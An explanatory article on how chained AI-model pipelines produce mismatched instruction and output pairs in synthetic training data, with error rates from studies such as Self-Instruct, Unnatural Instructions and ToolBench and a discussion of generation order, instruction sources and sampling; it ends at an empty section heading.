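# Mismatched instructions and outputs in training data made by chains of models

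## How models in sequence produce a training pair, and what can go wrong

In a chained pipeline, the output of one call to an AI model becomes the input of the next, and the last step produces an example for training a model. Developers use these pipelines to make instruction data. Each example, called a training pair, consists of an instruction, any input the instruction needs (such as an article to summarise), and the output the model being trained should learn to give. Different calls usually write the different parts, and the parts can fail to fit together. A pair is a mismatch if its output is an incorrect response to its instruction and input.

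### Instruction tuning

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. After instruction tuning, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

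Instruction tuning is further training on many instructions together with good answers to them. The usual technique is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the supplied answers. The loss, the quantity that this training reduces, has the following form in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy cost of such training:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

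Here *x* is the instruction with its input, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the target output, and *p*θ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, assigns to each output token given the instruction and the output so far. The sum includes only the output tokens. Lambert explains that developers mask out the prompt so that the model learns to produce responses rather than predict what users will ask.

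This formula does not depend on whether *y* is true or whether it answers *x*. If the target output contains a wrong number, training raises the probability of that number after that instruction, just as it would for a correct one.

### Why models write both halves

The first instruction datasets came from people. According to *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2024), a study of errors in instruction data, some researchers wrapped existing language datasets in hand-written instruction templates, while others paid annotators to write pairs from scratch or collected them from forums and wikis. This work is slow. *Self-Instruct* (2023), the paper behind the best-known chained pipeline, notes that thinking up new tasks takes creativity, solving them takes expertise, and human writers tend to return to the same popular tasks. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025)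 adds that privacy is another obstacle and that people also make errors.

Models are cheap by comparison. The *Self-Instruct* dataset cost about $600 to generate at December 2022 prices, or less than a cent per pair. Quality was the weak point at first. Lambert dates the improvement to the GPT-4 generation of models and says that strong models now write better responses than most human writers can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes synthetic data as a once-niche technique that is now a core component of training. Datasets have also grown. Alpaca, from 2023, has 52,000 pairs and roughly 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of worked reasoning, has more than a million examples and about 10 billion tokens. No team reads that much text by hand, so most pairs reach the student model without anyone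 having looked at them.

The model that writes the outputs is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. The teacher is usually the stronger model, and developers call the transfer from teacher to student distillation. Distillation originally passed on the teacher's full set of probabilities over possible next tokens, but supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data passes on only the finished text, which *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* describes as hard labels. The student therefore trains the same way on an answer the teacher would give about half the time as on one it would give every time, and nothing in the text flags a mismatch.

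### The four steps of Self-Instruct

*Self-Instruct*, which first circulated in 2022, used GPT-3 to write the training data, then trained the same model on it. At the time, GPT-3 was a base model with almost no ability to follow instructions.

Self-Instruct began with 175 handwritten seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. To get new instructions, it had GPT-3 continue a numbered list of eight existing ones. Six came from the human seeds and two from earlier rounds of generation, a mix meant to keep the new tasks varied.

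A separate call then checked whether each new instruction described a classification task, one with a small, fixed set of possible answers, such as labelling a review positive or negative. Its prompt contained 12 examples of classification tasks and 19 of other tasks. The result isn't included in the training pair, but it determines the order in which the next step works.

For tasks other than classification, GPT-3 wrote the input first and then the output. Told to sort a list, it would make up a list and then sort it. This order worked badly for classification because the inputs leaned towards one label. For an instruction to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences. The researchers reversed the order for classification tasks, so that GPT-3 first listed the possible labels and then wrote an input for each one. In these pairs, the input is the part that may not fit.

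The last step filtered the results by rule. ROUGE-L scores the similarity of two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, and a new instruction entered the pool only if its score against every existing one was below 0.7. The filter also removed instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph", instructions that were too long or too short, exact duplicates, identical inputs with different outputs, and outputs that repeated the input. Whatever passed went back into the pool, and the loop repeated until it had produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked instances.

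These rules check length, wording and repetition, but not whether an output is right. An expert who read a sample of 200 pairs found that only 54% were valid in every part.

Self-Instruct as a complete recipe is now mainly of historical interest, but later methods still use parts of it. *SeRL* (2025), a method for training models with little data, uses the same 0.7 threshold and a similar list of forbidden words. The chains of 2025 and 2026 produce text, code, tool calls and images. For text, Yu and colleagues get a model to plan first and then write a reasoning problem and its answer together, while *FineInstructions* (2026) fits instruction templates to existing documents. Abed and Lukic (2025), in *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks*, built nearly 800,000 programming examples, each with a task, a reasoning trace, a solution and tests for the solution.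 In *TOUCAN* (2025), models from three families attempt synthetic tasks with real online tools, and the record of their tool calls becomes the output to imitate.

Image chains make editing triplets, each with an original image, an instruction and an edited image. In *VIBE* (2026), one model checks whether the instruction can apply to the photograph, and slightly rewords or discards it if it cannot. A separate image-editing model then produces the edited image. Many of the newer chains also combine rules like those in Self-Instruct with a model judge, which decides whether a finished pair is sound.

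### Kinds of mismatch

Alpaca's makers at Stanford followed the original recipe, Self-Instruct, but used text-davinci-003, a later and better OpenAI model that already followed instructions. Volunteers later corrected many of the pairs. Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared the original Alpaca with the corrected version. They also compared Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection that people had assembled from older datasets, before and after its final review. They sorted the errors into six categories. In the table, the examples of incorrect output and broken formatting come from Super-NaturalInstructions and the other four from Alpaca.

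| Kind of error | Instruction and input | Output | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | A science question with options A to D | "1" | The answer should be a letter |
| Factual or arithmetic error | Calculate the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 | 6.4 | The mean is 6.8 |
| Noise | Write an essay on public transportation; the input field reads "No input required" | An essay on public transportation | A leftover from the generation process sits in the input |
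| Underspecified input | Write a tweet summarising an article on an animal rescue in Thailand; the input reads "The article" | A tweet about the rescue of 63 bears | There is no article |
| Need for an image, table or web page that the model lacks | Summarise a New York Times article; the input is a web address | A summary of an article about the impact of AI | The model could not open the page |
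| Broken formatting | State which event in a short story led to another | "I decide togotothe tidepool", and so on | Spaces are missing |

In the arithmetic example, the output correctly explains that one adds the numbers and divides by how many there are, gets the correct sum of 34, and sets up the correct division by 5, but then gives 6.4 instead of 6.8. A student model given this pair therefore trains on a sound method with one false result. "Incorrect output" also covers empty outputs, reversed yes/no labels, ungrammatical text, and responses that are on topic but do something else, such as code for computing an average when the instruction asked for the average itself.

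The taxonomy is somewhat broader than mismatch, so the counts below include other faults. The essay on public transportation, for example, is a good response to its instruction despite the stray phrase in the input field. Of the 146 faulty items in the Alpaca part of the benchmark, 77 fall under noise, 29 need something other than text or a tool, 14 are factual or arithmetic errors, 13 have incorrect outputs and 13 have underspecified inputs. The annotators drew these items from pairs that the volunteers had already changed or removed. The proportions therefore reflect what the volunteers noticed, and noise is easy to notice, so they are a poor guide to how often each fault occurs in Alpaca as a whole.

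Whether a missing image or web page is an error depends on the models involved. The annotators assumed a text-only student without tools. Many current models can open a web page, so it is reasonable to ask them to summarise an article from its address. The pair is still bad, because the teacher wrote both the address and the summary without being able to visit any page. The article may not even exist, and a student with a browser would learn from this pair to describe a page it had not read.

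Some faults are random, and others are systematic, recurring in the same form for the same kind of instruction. The wrong mean looks like a random slip. In Super-NaturalInstructions, by contrast, the annotators found 17 tasks in which at least 90% of the outputs that reviewers had changed contained an error. One task in the collection is to decide whether two sentences paraphrase each other. A sample item from it has its label reversed, with the answer "Yes" for one sentence about the Standard & Poor's 500 and another about the Nasdaq. If a whole task has its labels reversed, the student is trained on a consistent but false rule.

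All these categories have unclear boundaries. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used expert annotators, who still overlooked crucial details, revised their verdicts in discussion, and sometimes disagreed substantially about what counts as an error. The scheme also leaves out toxicity and safety, and the team does not claim it is complete.

### Where the fault sits

Asking which half of the pair is wrong helps people find or fix mismatches. The expert who reviewed the *Self-Instruct* data assessed the instruction, input and output separately, and the resulting examples show how these faults differ.

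A bad instruction spoils the pair before the teacher writes the output. GPT-3 produced the instruction "The house on fire! go!" and followed it with directions for putting out the fire with a pan of water; the reviewer rejected both the instruction and the output. An unusable input has the same effect. In another example, the instruction asks which job candidate has the highest salary, the input gives each candidate a row of unlabeled consecutive numbers, and the output is "Highest salary". A better teacher could fix either pair only by answering with a request for clarification. Weber-Genzel and colleagues think a model should respond this way when the input is missing, and a pair with such an answer would not be a mismatch. They left open whether a poor input with a good output helps or harms the student, and told their annotators to judge the output alone where they could.

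In the example of the mean of five numbers, the instruction is good but the output is wrong. Someone usually has to solve the task, or at least check the working, to catch this kind of error. The instruction is still worth keeping, and a new output is enough to fix the pair.

Third, the instruction and the output can each be sound but not belong together. Weber-Genzel and colleagues created this fault on purpose in some tasks by giving each pair, with a probability of one half, the output of a different pair. Research on paired data calls the general problem noisy correspondence, which *Learning with Dual-level Noisy Correspondence for Multi-modal Entity Alignment* (2025) defines to include unrelated samples that a dataset wrongly treats as associated. It is sometimes hard to tell a mismatch from an output that is simply wrong. GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with a short Python class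 that returns a salary. The reviewer marked this as a wrong output, though it would pass as the answer to a programming exercise.

Image editing is especially prone to this fault. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes an image model whose developers pooled about 90 million raw triplets (a source image, an instruction and an edited image), and reports that such triplets often contain edits inconsistent with their instructions. An editing model asked to remove a lamp might return a flawless photograph in which the lamp is still there and the wall has changed colour. The error can also arise when a model looks at two finished images and writes an instruction to connect them. *EditCaption* (2026) found that vision-language models, which take in both images and text, systematically make mistakes about orientation, viewpoint and fine detail in this task. The instruction may read well but describe a change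 that never happened. Checking the instruction or the image alone would miss the fault, so the two have to be compared. A developer who finds a mismatch can either make a new edit that follows the instruction or write a new instruction that describes the edit.

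## How errors build up from one stage to the next

A training pair is sound only if every stage that wrote part of it succeeded, so a large share of a chain's pairs can be faulty even when each stage does fairly well. That share is larger when the stages' errors fall on different pairs than when they fall on the same ones.

### Multiplying success rates

Suppose a chain writes an instruction, then an input, then an output. Let *I* stand for a valid instruction, *X* for an input that fits it, and *Y* for an output that correctly answers both. The share of sound pairs is

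$$P(I, X, Y) = P(I)\; P(X \mid I)\; P(Y \mid I, X)$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the last factor is the share of correct outputs among pairs whose instruction and input were already sound. The equation holds whether or not the faults are independent. If three stages each succeed 95% of the time, 86% of pairs are sound. For 95% of pairs to be sound, each stage must succeed 98.3% of the time if there are three stages, or 99% if there are five.

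The overall success rates can be multiplied together, as *P(I)P(X)P(Y)*, only if the faults are independent, meaning that a bad input does not make a wrong output more likely. But outputs written for unusable inputs are mostly wrong, so bad inputs already lower *P(Y)*, and multiplying by *P(X)* counts them twice.

An expert reviewed 200 pairs for *Self-Instruct* and found a valid instruction in 92% of them, a fitting input in 79% and a correct output in 58%. If these faults were independent, about 42% of pairs would be valid in every part, but the reviewer found 54%. Given the three rates, the share could have been anywhere from 29%, if every fault fell on a different pair, to 58%, if every pair with a bad instruction or input also had a wrong output. The actual share is close to the top of that range, so the faults mostly fell on the same pairs.

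This also means that GPT-3 answered sound requests, those with a good instruction and a good input, more accurately than the overall rate of 58%. Its success rate on them is 54% divided by their share of all pairs. *Self-Instruct* doesn't give that share, but it must be between 71% (if no pair had both faults) and 79% (the rate for inputs alone). GPT-3 therefore answered between 68% and 76% of sound requests correctly. When the instruction or input was bad, its success rate was only 14% to 19%, since 4% of all pairs had a correct output despite such a fault.

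A perfect model at the last stage could have made at most the same 71% to 79% of these pairs valid throughout, because it would still have been answering some broken requests. *Self-Instruct* reports a test in which a better model regenerated every output and the instructions and inputs were left alone. GPT-3 trained on the new data did 10% better in human evaluation. The new pairs weren't reviewed, so it isn't known how close they came to the maximum. In the original review, one of the paper's authors did all the labelling, and the sample of 200 leaves a margin of about seven percentage points either way on the 54%.

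### Where other early datasets lost their pairs

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Given three example tasks, the model wrote a fourth, consisting of an instruction, an input and any constraints on the form of the answer. A separate call then generated the output. The researchers checked 200 results by hand and found 113 correct. In 9 the instruction was incomprehensible, in 35 the input did not match the task, and in 43 the output was wrong.

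These numbers add up to 200, so each pair appears in one group only. If the reviewers put each faulty pair under its first fault, the counts convert directly into conditional success rates:

- instructions: 191 of 200, or about 96%
- inputs, given a good instruction: 156 of 191, or about 82%
- outputs, given a good instruction and input: 113 of 156, or about 72%

The product of these rates is the observed 56.5%. Honovich and colleagues don't state how they classified pairs with several faults, which affects the input and output rates. If ten of the 43 pairs with wrong outputs also had a bad input, the input rate would fall to 76% and the output rate would rise to 77%. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, the reviewers marked "False" as the wrong answer to whether Santa Claus lives at the North Pole.

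Tool use is a harder test because an output has to name the right functions and fill in the right values. ToolBench and ToolAlpaca are datasets for training models to call software functions. In both, ChatGPT wrote the user's request and then the sequence of calls that should fulfil it. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) used gpt-3.5-turbo to judge all 125,000 training examples in ToolBench and all 4,200 in ToolAlpaca. The model flagged the instruction in 47.3% of ToolBench examples, the call sequence in 74.4%, and at least one of them in 84.0%. The figures for ToolAlpaca were 27.2%, 35.5% and 44.8%.

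These three numbers are enough to work out how often the calls were right after a good instruction and after a bad one. In ToolBench, both parts were good in 16.0% of examples, and the instruction was good in 52.7%. The calls were right but the instruction bad in 84.0% − 74.4% = 9.6%. So

$$P(\text{right calls} \mid \text{good instruction}) = \frac{0.160}{0.527} \approx 0.30$$

$$P(\text{right calls} \mid \text{bad instruction}) = \frac{0.096}{0.473} \approx 0.20$$

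The same calculation for ToolAlpaca gives 76% and 34%.

| Dataset | Sound before the last stage | Last stage succeeds after sound material | Last stage succeeds after faulty material | Sound throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 71–79% | 68–76% | 14–19% | 54% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 78% | 72% | not reported | 56.5% |
| ToolBench | 53% | 30% | 20% | 16% |
| ToolAlpaca | 73% | 76% | 34% | 55% |

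ToolBench has errors at both stages, but mostly at the second. If every instruction had been good and ChatGPT had still got the calls right only 30% of the time, 30% of the examples would be sound. If the instructions had stayed the same and ChatGPT had got the calls right for every good one, 53% would be sound. Iskander and colleagues note that a ToolBench request can need up to five calls, sometimes to unrelated tools, and that the documentation of its real-world functions is often unclear. ToolAlpaca's documentation, which ChatGPT rewrote, is cleaner, and its requests need at most two calls.

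The judge checked for more than mismatch. It failed instructions whose requests were unrelated, such as one asking for details of basketball players and then for a Chuck Norris joke, and call sequences that included a redundant call. It agreed with human labels on the overall verdict for 86% of a small ToolBench sample and 76% of a ToolAlpaca one. Some of its mistakes probably make the two stages look more closely linked than they are. The judge extracted the needed values from an instruction to decide whether it was specific enough, and used the same kind of extraction to decide whether the calls contained the right values, so one misreading could make it find faults in both the instruction and the calls. Human reviewers found 32.7% of 674 instructions from ToolBench's separate test set unsolvable with the available tools, while the judge found 18.2% unsolvable in the training set.

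A link between faults doesn't prove that one caused the other. Unclear documentation can lead ChatGPT to write both a bad request and bad calls, and a difficult task can cause separate errors at both stages. Repairing only the faulty instructions in ToolAlpaca may therefore not raise the share of correct calls for those examples from 34% to 76%.

### What a later model does with a faulty request

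When an instruction leaves out information, the model writing the call may make it up. In one example from Iskander and colleagues, a user asks for the weather at "a specific location" without naming it, and the recorded call looks up San Francisco. They found that wrong values were more common in calls when the instructions were vague, and suggest that the model invents a value to finish the task. The correlation was modest, partly because ToolBench calls often contained wrong values even when the instruction was specific. For example, one request gives a blog's name as "The Creative Mind", but the call leaves the name empty.

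Sometimes the model makes up the whole input. An instruction in the *Self-Instruct* data asks for an author's attitude towards part-time work but comes with no text. In its output, GPT-3 wrote a paragraph on part-time work and then concluded that the paragraph's author seems positive. The reviewer accepted the output but rejected the input. A student model given this pair is trained to invent a document and then report on it.

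A model may also answer a similar question that it can handle instead of the one it was given. For example, GPT-3 wrote an instruction to check whether any of the reader's friends enjoy football or chess. This instruction makes little sense for a language model, but GPT-3 responded with a Python function that searches a list of friends. The reviewer rejected the instruction but accepted the code.

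An instruction-tuned teacher given an incomplete request may refuse or ask for the missing information. This is a mismatch only if the teacher has misjudged a request it could have fulfilled. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, make incomplete requests on purpose. Their chain first builds a complete function call, then withholds a required value from the user's request, as in "Book a flight leaving Paris tomorrow", and records the omission. The target output for such a request is no function call. The omission causes no mismatch because the later stages have a record of it.

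False premises are harder to notice. Honovich and colleagues describe an instruction that promises a list of countries and capitals, and clues for identifying a country. The input contains only the clue "This capital city is on two different continents", and the output is "Istanbul, Turkey". The researchers counted the pair as faulty because the list was missing, but cited it as an example of a faulty pair that is still informative, since Istanbul lies in both Europe and Asia. But Turkey's capital is Ankara. The model answered without the list, and answered as if the city were a capital because the clue said so.

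*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, describes the same pattern in longer tasks. An early step leaves out a filter or picks the wrong column of a table, later steps build on the result as if it were correct, and the final answer is wrong but consistent with everything before it. A check that only compares neighbouring steps would miss the error. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) gives some idea of how often errors start in the last stage, although its chain produces fact-checking verdicts rather than training pairs. The chain writes questions about a claim, answers them, and then labels the claim true or false. Human annotators traced 59% of its errors to insufficient evidence, 24% to the answers, 14% to the questions and 3% to the final label. A developer who checked only the last step would have missed the causes of nearly all the errors.

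### When a later stage repairs the fault

Using a better model helps with badly worded requests, because a capable model can often work out what they mean. But it can't recover a value that appears nowhere in its context. A stronger model may recognise that the value is missing, or it may make a more believable guess.

Whether a later stage can repair an error also depends on what it is allowed to change. If it can only add an output, a broken instruction stays in the pair however good the output is. The checking model in *VIBE* can reword or discard an instruction that doesn't suit the photograph. Some material from earlier stages never enters the pair, such as a plan, a list of topics or the constraints that Honovich and colleagues delete after generating the output. A later model that ignores a mistake in such material can still produce a sound pair.

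Honovich and colleagues tested how much the quality of each stage matters by swapping in plain GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. They trained a student on 2,000 examples from each version of the chain and scored its answers by their word overlap with reference answers. The student scored 48.7 when text-davinci-002 handled both stages, 44.2 when GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs and text-davinci-002 wrote the outputs, and 4.1 when GPT-3 wrote everything. A good model at the second stage could thus produce useful training data from a weaker model's requests. The score fell to 4.1 because GPT-3 often began with the right answer and then failed to stop, so better post-processing might have made many of those outputs usable.

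### Longer chains

If every step keeps a sound item sound with probability *a*, and no step repairs anything, the sound share after *k* steps is *a* to the power *k*. At 95% per step, that is 60% after ten steps and 36% after twenty. Repair changes this considerably. Let *r* be the probability that a step fixes a faulty item, and *s*ₖ the share of sound items after step *k*. Then

$$s_{k+1} = a\,s_k + r\,(1 - s_k)$$

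With *a* at 95% and *r* at 10%, the sound share is 73% after ten steps and never falls below about 67%, no matter how long the chain is. Even a modest ability to correct earlier work therefore helps a lot in a long chain, and much less in one with two or three stages.

Assuming a constant *a* is often too optimistic. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises experiments in which models looked up numbers and kept a running total over many very simple steps. Accuracy per step fell as the series went on. Models also made more errors when their context contained earlier errors, and larger models were no less prone to this. The effect disappeared when the models reasoned at length before answering. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that asking a model to check its own work did not fully remove the effect, while showing it only its most recent steps helped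 a lot. This remedy suits tasks where each step depends only on the last few.

This matters most for training examples that record one long session, such as a series of tool calls. A pipeline that starts a fresh call for each stage and passes on only the finished product doesn't give the model its whole history. Self-Instruct is a partial exception, because its prompts included some instructions from earlier rounds and GPT-3 could imitate its own bad ones. The review doesn't separate early rounds from late ones, so the size of this effect is unknown.

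A later stage can also copy an error many times. Honovich and colleagues expanded 68,478 examples to 240,670 by having a model reword the instructions while keeping the inputs and outputs the same. Each wrong output therefore appears about three and a half times on average. The 200 examples they checked came from the smaller set, so the 56.5% figure doesn't account for any faults the rewording introduced.

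### Stage success rates in newer chains

The models used to make these four datasets date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Few newer stage-by-stage error rates are available, but those that exist are lower.

The most useful figures come from *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a dataset of competitive programming problems. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote candidate solutions. The chain ran the candidates on generated test inputs, took the most common result as the expected output, and kept the best-performing solution. In a human review of 150 tasks, 90.0% were well defined, 87.3% had a correct solution, and 87.3% had correct expected outputs. Wu and colleagues don't report how many tasks met all three criteria. From the first two rates, between 77% and 87% of the tasks were both well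 defined and correctly solved, so the solution stage succeeded on 86% to 97% of the well-defined tasks. This is well above the 68% to 76% for GPT-3 in Self-Instruct, even though the X-Coder problems were much harder.

Of the remaining errors in the expected outputs, 94% came from tasks that asked for a function but did not specify how a program should read its input and print its result. The tests for these tasks had empty expected outputs. A simple rule can detect this pattern, and removing it would cut the error rate in the expected outputs from 12.7% to below 1%. Measuring the fault rate of each stage separately would have hidden the cause, because the errors appear at the end of the chain but the omission is earlier, in the task.

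Greenstein and colleagues applied four of the criteria from *Quality Matters* to three newer tool-use datasets, with human annotators checking 100 examples from each. The average pass rate was 90% for ToolACE, 87% for their own data and 80% for APIGen. The automatic judge's figures for the same four criteria average 73% for ToolBench and 83% for ToolAlpaca. The comparison is rough because people labelled the newer datasets and a model labelled ToolBench and ToolAlpaca. The averages also don't show how many examples pass all four criteria. With an average of 90%, that share could be anywhere from 61% to 90%, depending on how much the faults overlap.

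Filters account for part of the improvement. Greenstein and colleagues report that, during development, 20% to 50% of a single stage's raw output typically failed their checks. At those rates, three stages in a row with nothing removed between them would leave 13% to 51% of examples sound. Wu and colleagues also discarded the tasks on which GPT-5 could not pass a single test, about 37% of the total, because they took this failure as a sign that the task was probably ambiguous or underspecified.

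*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a chain in which gpt-5.4 writes questions about a table of telecom customers and three other models each write a database query to answer them. The chain accepted 1,482 of 1,598 final records (93%), but accepted records can still be wrong. For example, the table stores data use in bytes, so if all three models failed to convert to gigabytes, they would agree on a wrong answer.

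*AffToM* (2026) reports error rates for three successive stages of a chain that writes questions about what characters in a video believe and feel. People checked 20 complete runs and found errors in 3.7% of the details at the stage that extracts events, 5.2% at the stage that describes the characters' mental states, and 7.4% at the stage that writes the questions and answers. Accumulated errors may not explain this rise, because the stages differ in difficulty, use different models and had different checklists. The rates are per detail, so the share of questions with at least one error can be higher. A question with three nested beliefs and a required format has four details that could be wrong. If each had an independent 7.4% chance of error, about 73% of such questions would be free of errors.

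## Arranging the chain so that fewer mismatches arise

Much of a dataset's mismatch rate depends on the order in which the chain writes the parts of a pair, where the instructions come from, the sampling settings and the choice of models, all of which the developer decides before any filter runs. Some of these decisions lower the number of faults, while others mainly move the fault to a different part of the pair, which can still help if that part is easier to check or replace.

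### Order of generation

Most chains generate the instruction first, then the input, then the output. This makes the last call an ordinary request, which instruction-tuned models handle well. If the output is wrong, the chain can generate a new one and keep the instruction and input.

This order gives the chain no control over which answers come up. In *Self-Instruct*, GPT-3 wrote mostly grammatical sentences for a grammar-checking task. Every pair could still have been correct, so the imbalance was not a mismatch, but a student model could do well on such data by always answering that there is no error.

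Writing the label first makes it possible to request equal numbers of each answer. *Self-Instruct* wrote the label first for the 11,584 of its 52,445 instructions that it had identified as classification tasks. The risk is then that the input doesn't fit the label. Suppose half the calls are for an ungrammatical sentence, and the model writes a correct one in a fifth of those cases. Then 10% of all pairs are mismatched, and the mismatch is systematic because every one of them labels a correct sentence as faulty. The expert review of the *Self-Instruct* data doesn't separate label-first from input-first examples, so the case for writing the label first rests on balance rather than accuracy.

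Instruction backtranslation starts with the output, an existing human text such as a web page about pruning roses, and a model writes an instruction that the text would answer. No teacher writes the answer, so none can invent facts in it, although the page's author may have made mistakes. The model may still write an instruction that doesn't match the text, such as a request for five tips when the page gives four. Changing a sentence of the instruction is often enough to fix this, and image-editing chains do something similar when they rewrite an instruction to fit the edited image. The page may also contain things that don't belong in a reply, such as a greeting to regular readers, and removing them requires editing the text.

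| Order | Part most at risk | Typical fault | Simplest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, input, output | Output | Wrong answer | Generate a new output |
| Instruction, label, input | Input | Input doesn't show what the label states | Relabel the input or write a new one |
| Existing text, then instruction | Instruction | Asks for more or less than the text gives | Rewrite the instruction |

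A chain can also write everything in one call. Honovich and colleagues compared this with their usual two calls by training students on 2,000 examples from each version. The students scored 46.9 with two calls and 45.2 with one. The researchers suspect the single call did worse because it had to use the same sampling settings for the input and the output.

Separate calls need to pass on the right information. In this chain, the first call also writes a note on the permitted answers, such as "True" or "False". The note only repeats information that should already be in the instruction. Even so, the score fell from 46.9 to 43.9 when the second call didn't receive the note, and to 41.7 when the first call didn't write it.

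### Sources of instructions

Handwritten seeds give a developer direct control over the kinds of task in the dataset, but the model also copies other features of the seeds. Honovich and colleagues tried five sets of three seed examples. Students trained on data from four of the sets scored between 46.0 and 46.9, while the student trained on data from the fifth scored 41.9. Only one example in the fifth set stated any limits on the answer, and 1,376 of the 2,000 tasks generated from that set stated none. For the other sets, the number of tasks without limits was between 28 and 880.

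*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses no seeds. In a chat model's input format, a marker opens the user's turn, the user's message follows, and further markers end the turn and open the model's reply. Magpie supplies only the opening marker. A user's request normally comes next, so the model writes one. The chain stops the model at the end of the turn and sends the request back in the normal way to get an answer. This works even with models whose developers masked out the prompts during instruction tuning. The researchers suggest that such models retain an implicit memory of what instructions look like.

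Xu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make 100,000 pairs with each approach. On AlpacaEval 2, a model judge compares a student's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After an adjustment for length, the judge preferred the student's answer 20.2% of the time with Magpie data and 7.2% with Self-Instruct data. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the narrow patterns that the seeds imposed. The gap was much smaller on IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. By the strict measure, the Self-Instruct student followed every instruction in 33% of prompts, while students trained on larger Magpie datasets did so in 30% to 37%. Magpie's advantage on AlpacaEval is therefore weak evidence of how many of its pairs are mismatched.

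Magpie reproduces the mix of requests the model tends to write. More than half of those from Llama-3-70B-Instruct sought information, and few needed reasoning. Models trained on the data were weak at mathematics until the researchers added 150,000 mathematics, coding and reasoning pairs, which they obtained by telling the model what kind of assistant it was. In longer conversations, the model sometimes fails to write the next message as the user, so the researchers added a reminder to the prompt.

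*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) takes its instructions from real users. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues started with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and 25 chatbots. They removed conversations flagged as toxic, kept each user's first message, and dropped duplicates, which left 453,889 instructions. They discarded the chatbots' replies and had newer models write the answers. They compared these instructions with Magpie's under two teachers, keeping the teacher and the number of pairs the same within each comparison. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10, models trained on the human instructions scored 6.20 with one teacher and 6.50 with the other, compared with 5.61 and 5.82 for Magpie.

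These comparisons are flawed because the students had trained on some of the test questions. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, found exact copies of 32.5% of MT-Bench's instructions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The team removed near-copies of test questions and trained again on 80,000 pairs per dataset. Training on one of the datasets from Ma and colleagues still gave better results than training on Magpie on two of three measures, including 37.5% against 25.2% on length-adjusted AlpacaEval. But the two datasets in this comparison had different teachers, so the difference may not come from the instructions. Human requests probably help, but it isn't clear by how much, and people also forget attachments and leave out details.

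Existing web text gives the chain a wide range of subjects, though Ichinose and colleagues note that its quality and coverage limit the result. Their comparison includes WebR-Basic, for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct rewrote web text into instructions and responses. This resembles backtranslation, except that the model also writes the output. A student model trained on WebR-Basic's 87,490 pairs scored 26.6 on WildBench, a test based on real users' requests. The same student scored 26.9 when trained instead on 299,912 Magpie pairs from the same teacher.

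### Sampling

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Another setting, top-p, limits the choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

Instructions need variety, and there is no single correct one, so Honovich and colleagues sampled them with a top-p of 0.99. They used greedy decoding for the outputs, where they wanted accuracy. *Magpie* does much the same, with temperatures from 1.0 to 1.25 for the instructions. As the temperature rose from 1.0 to 1.2, with no top-p limit, the average distance from each instruction to its nearest neighbour, a measure of variety, rose from 0.33 to 0.50, but the average quality rating fell from 3.19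 to 2.88 out of 5.

Greedy decoding may not produce the best training outputs. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, found that students did better when the teacher's answers were sampled at a higher temperature and top-p. The gain over greedy decoding was small, at 13.8 against 13.6 for one student and 16.8 against 16.6 for another. These scores are averages of win rates from model judges, which may reward richer writing, so they don't show that sampled answers are more often correct. Greedy decoding is still a sensible default for a sum or a label, but more variety is acceptable in an essay or a piece of advice.

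Ichinose and colleagues changed the decoding more radically. Their teacher picks the token *v* with the highest value of

$$s(v) = \log P_{\text{post}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log P_{\text{pre}}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where *P*post comes from the finished chat model and *P*pre from the base model it grew out of. Only tokens that the chat model considers reasonably likely are eligible. The aim is to favour what the model learned from instruction tuning and later training over general knowledge from its first training. Students' unadjusted win rates on AlpacaEval rose for all nine combinations of teacher and student, yet a model judge rated the answers themselves about the same as ordinary ones. Better student scores can therefore come from something other than fewer mismatches. The team has left reasoning tasks, where a single wrong token can spoil an answer, for future work.

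### The model that writes the outputs

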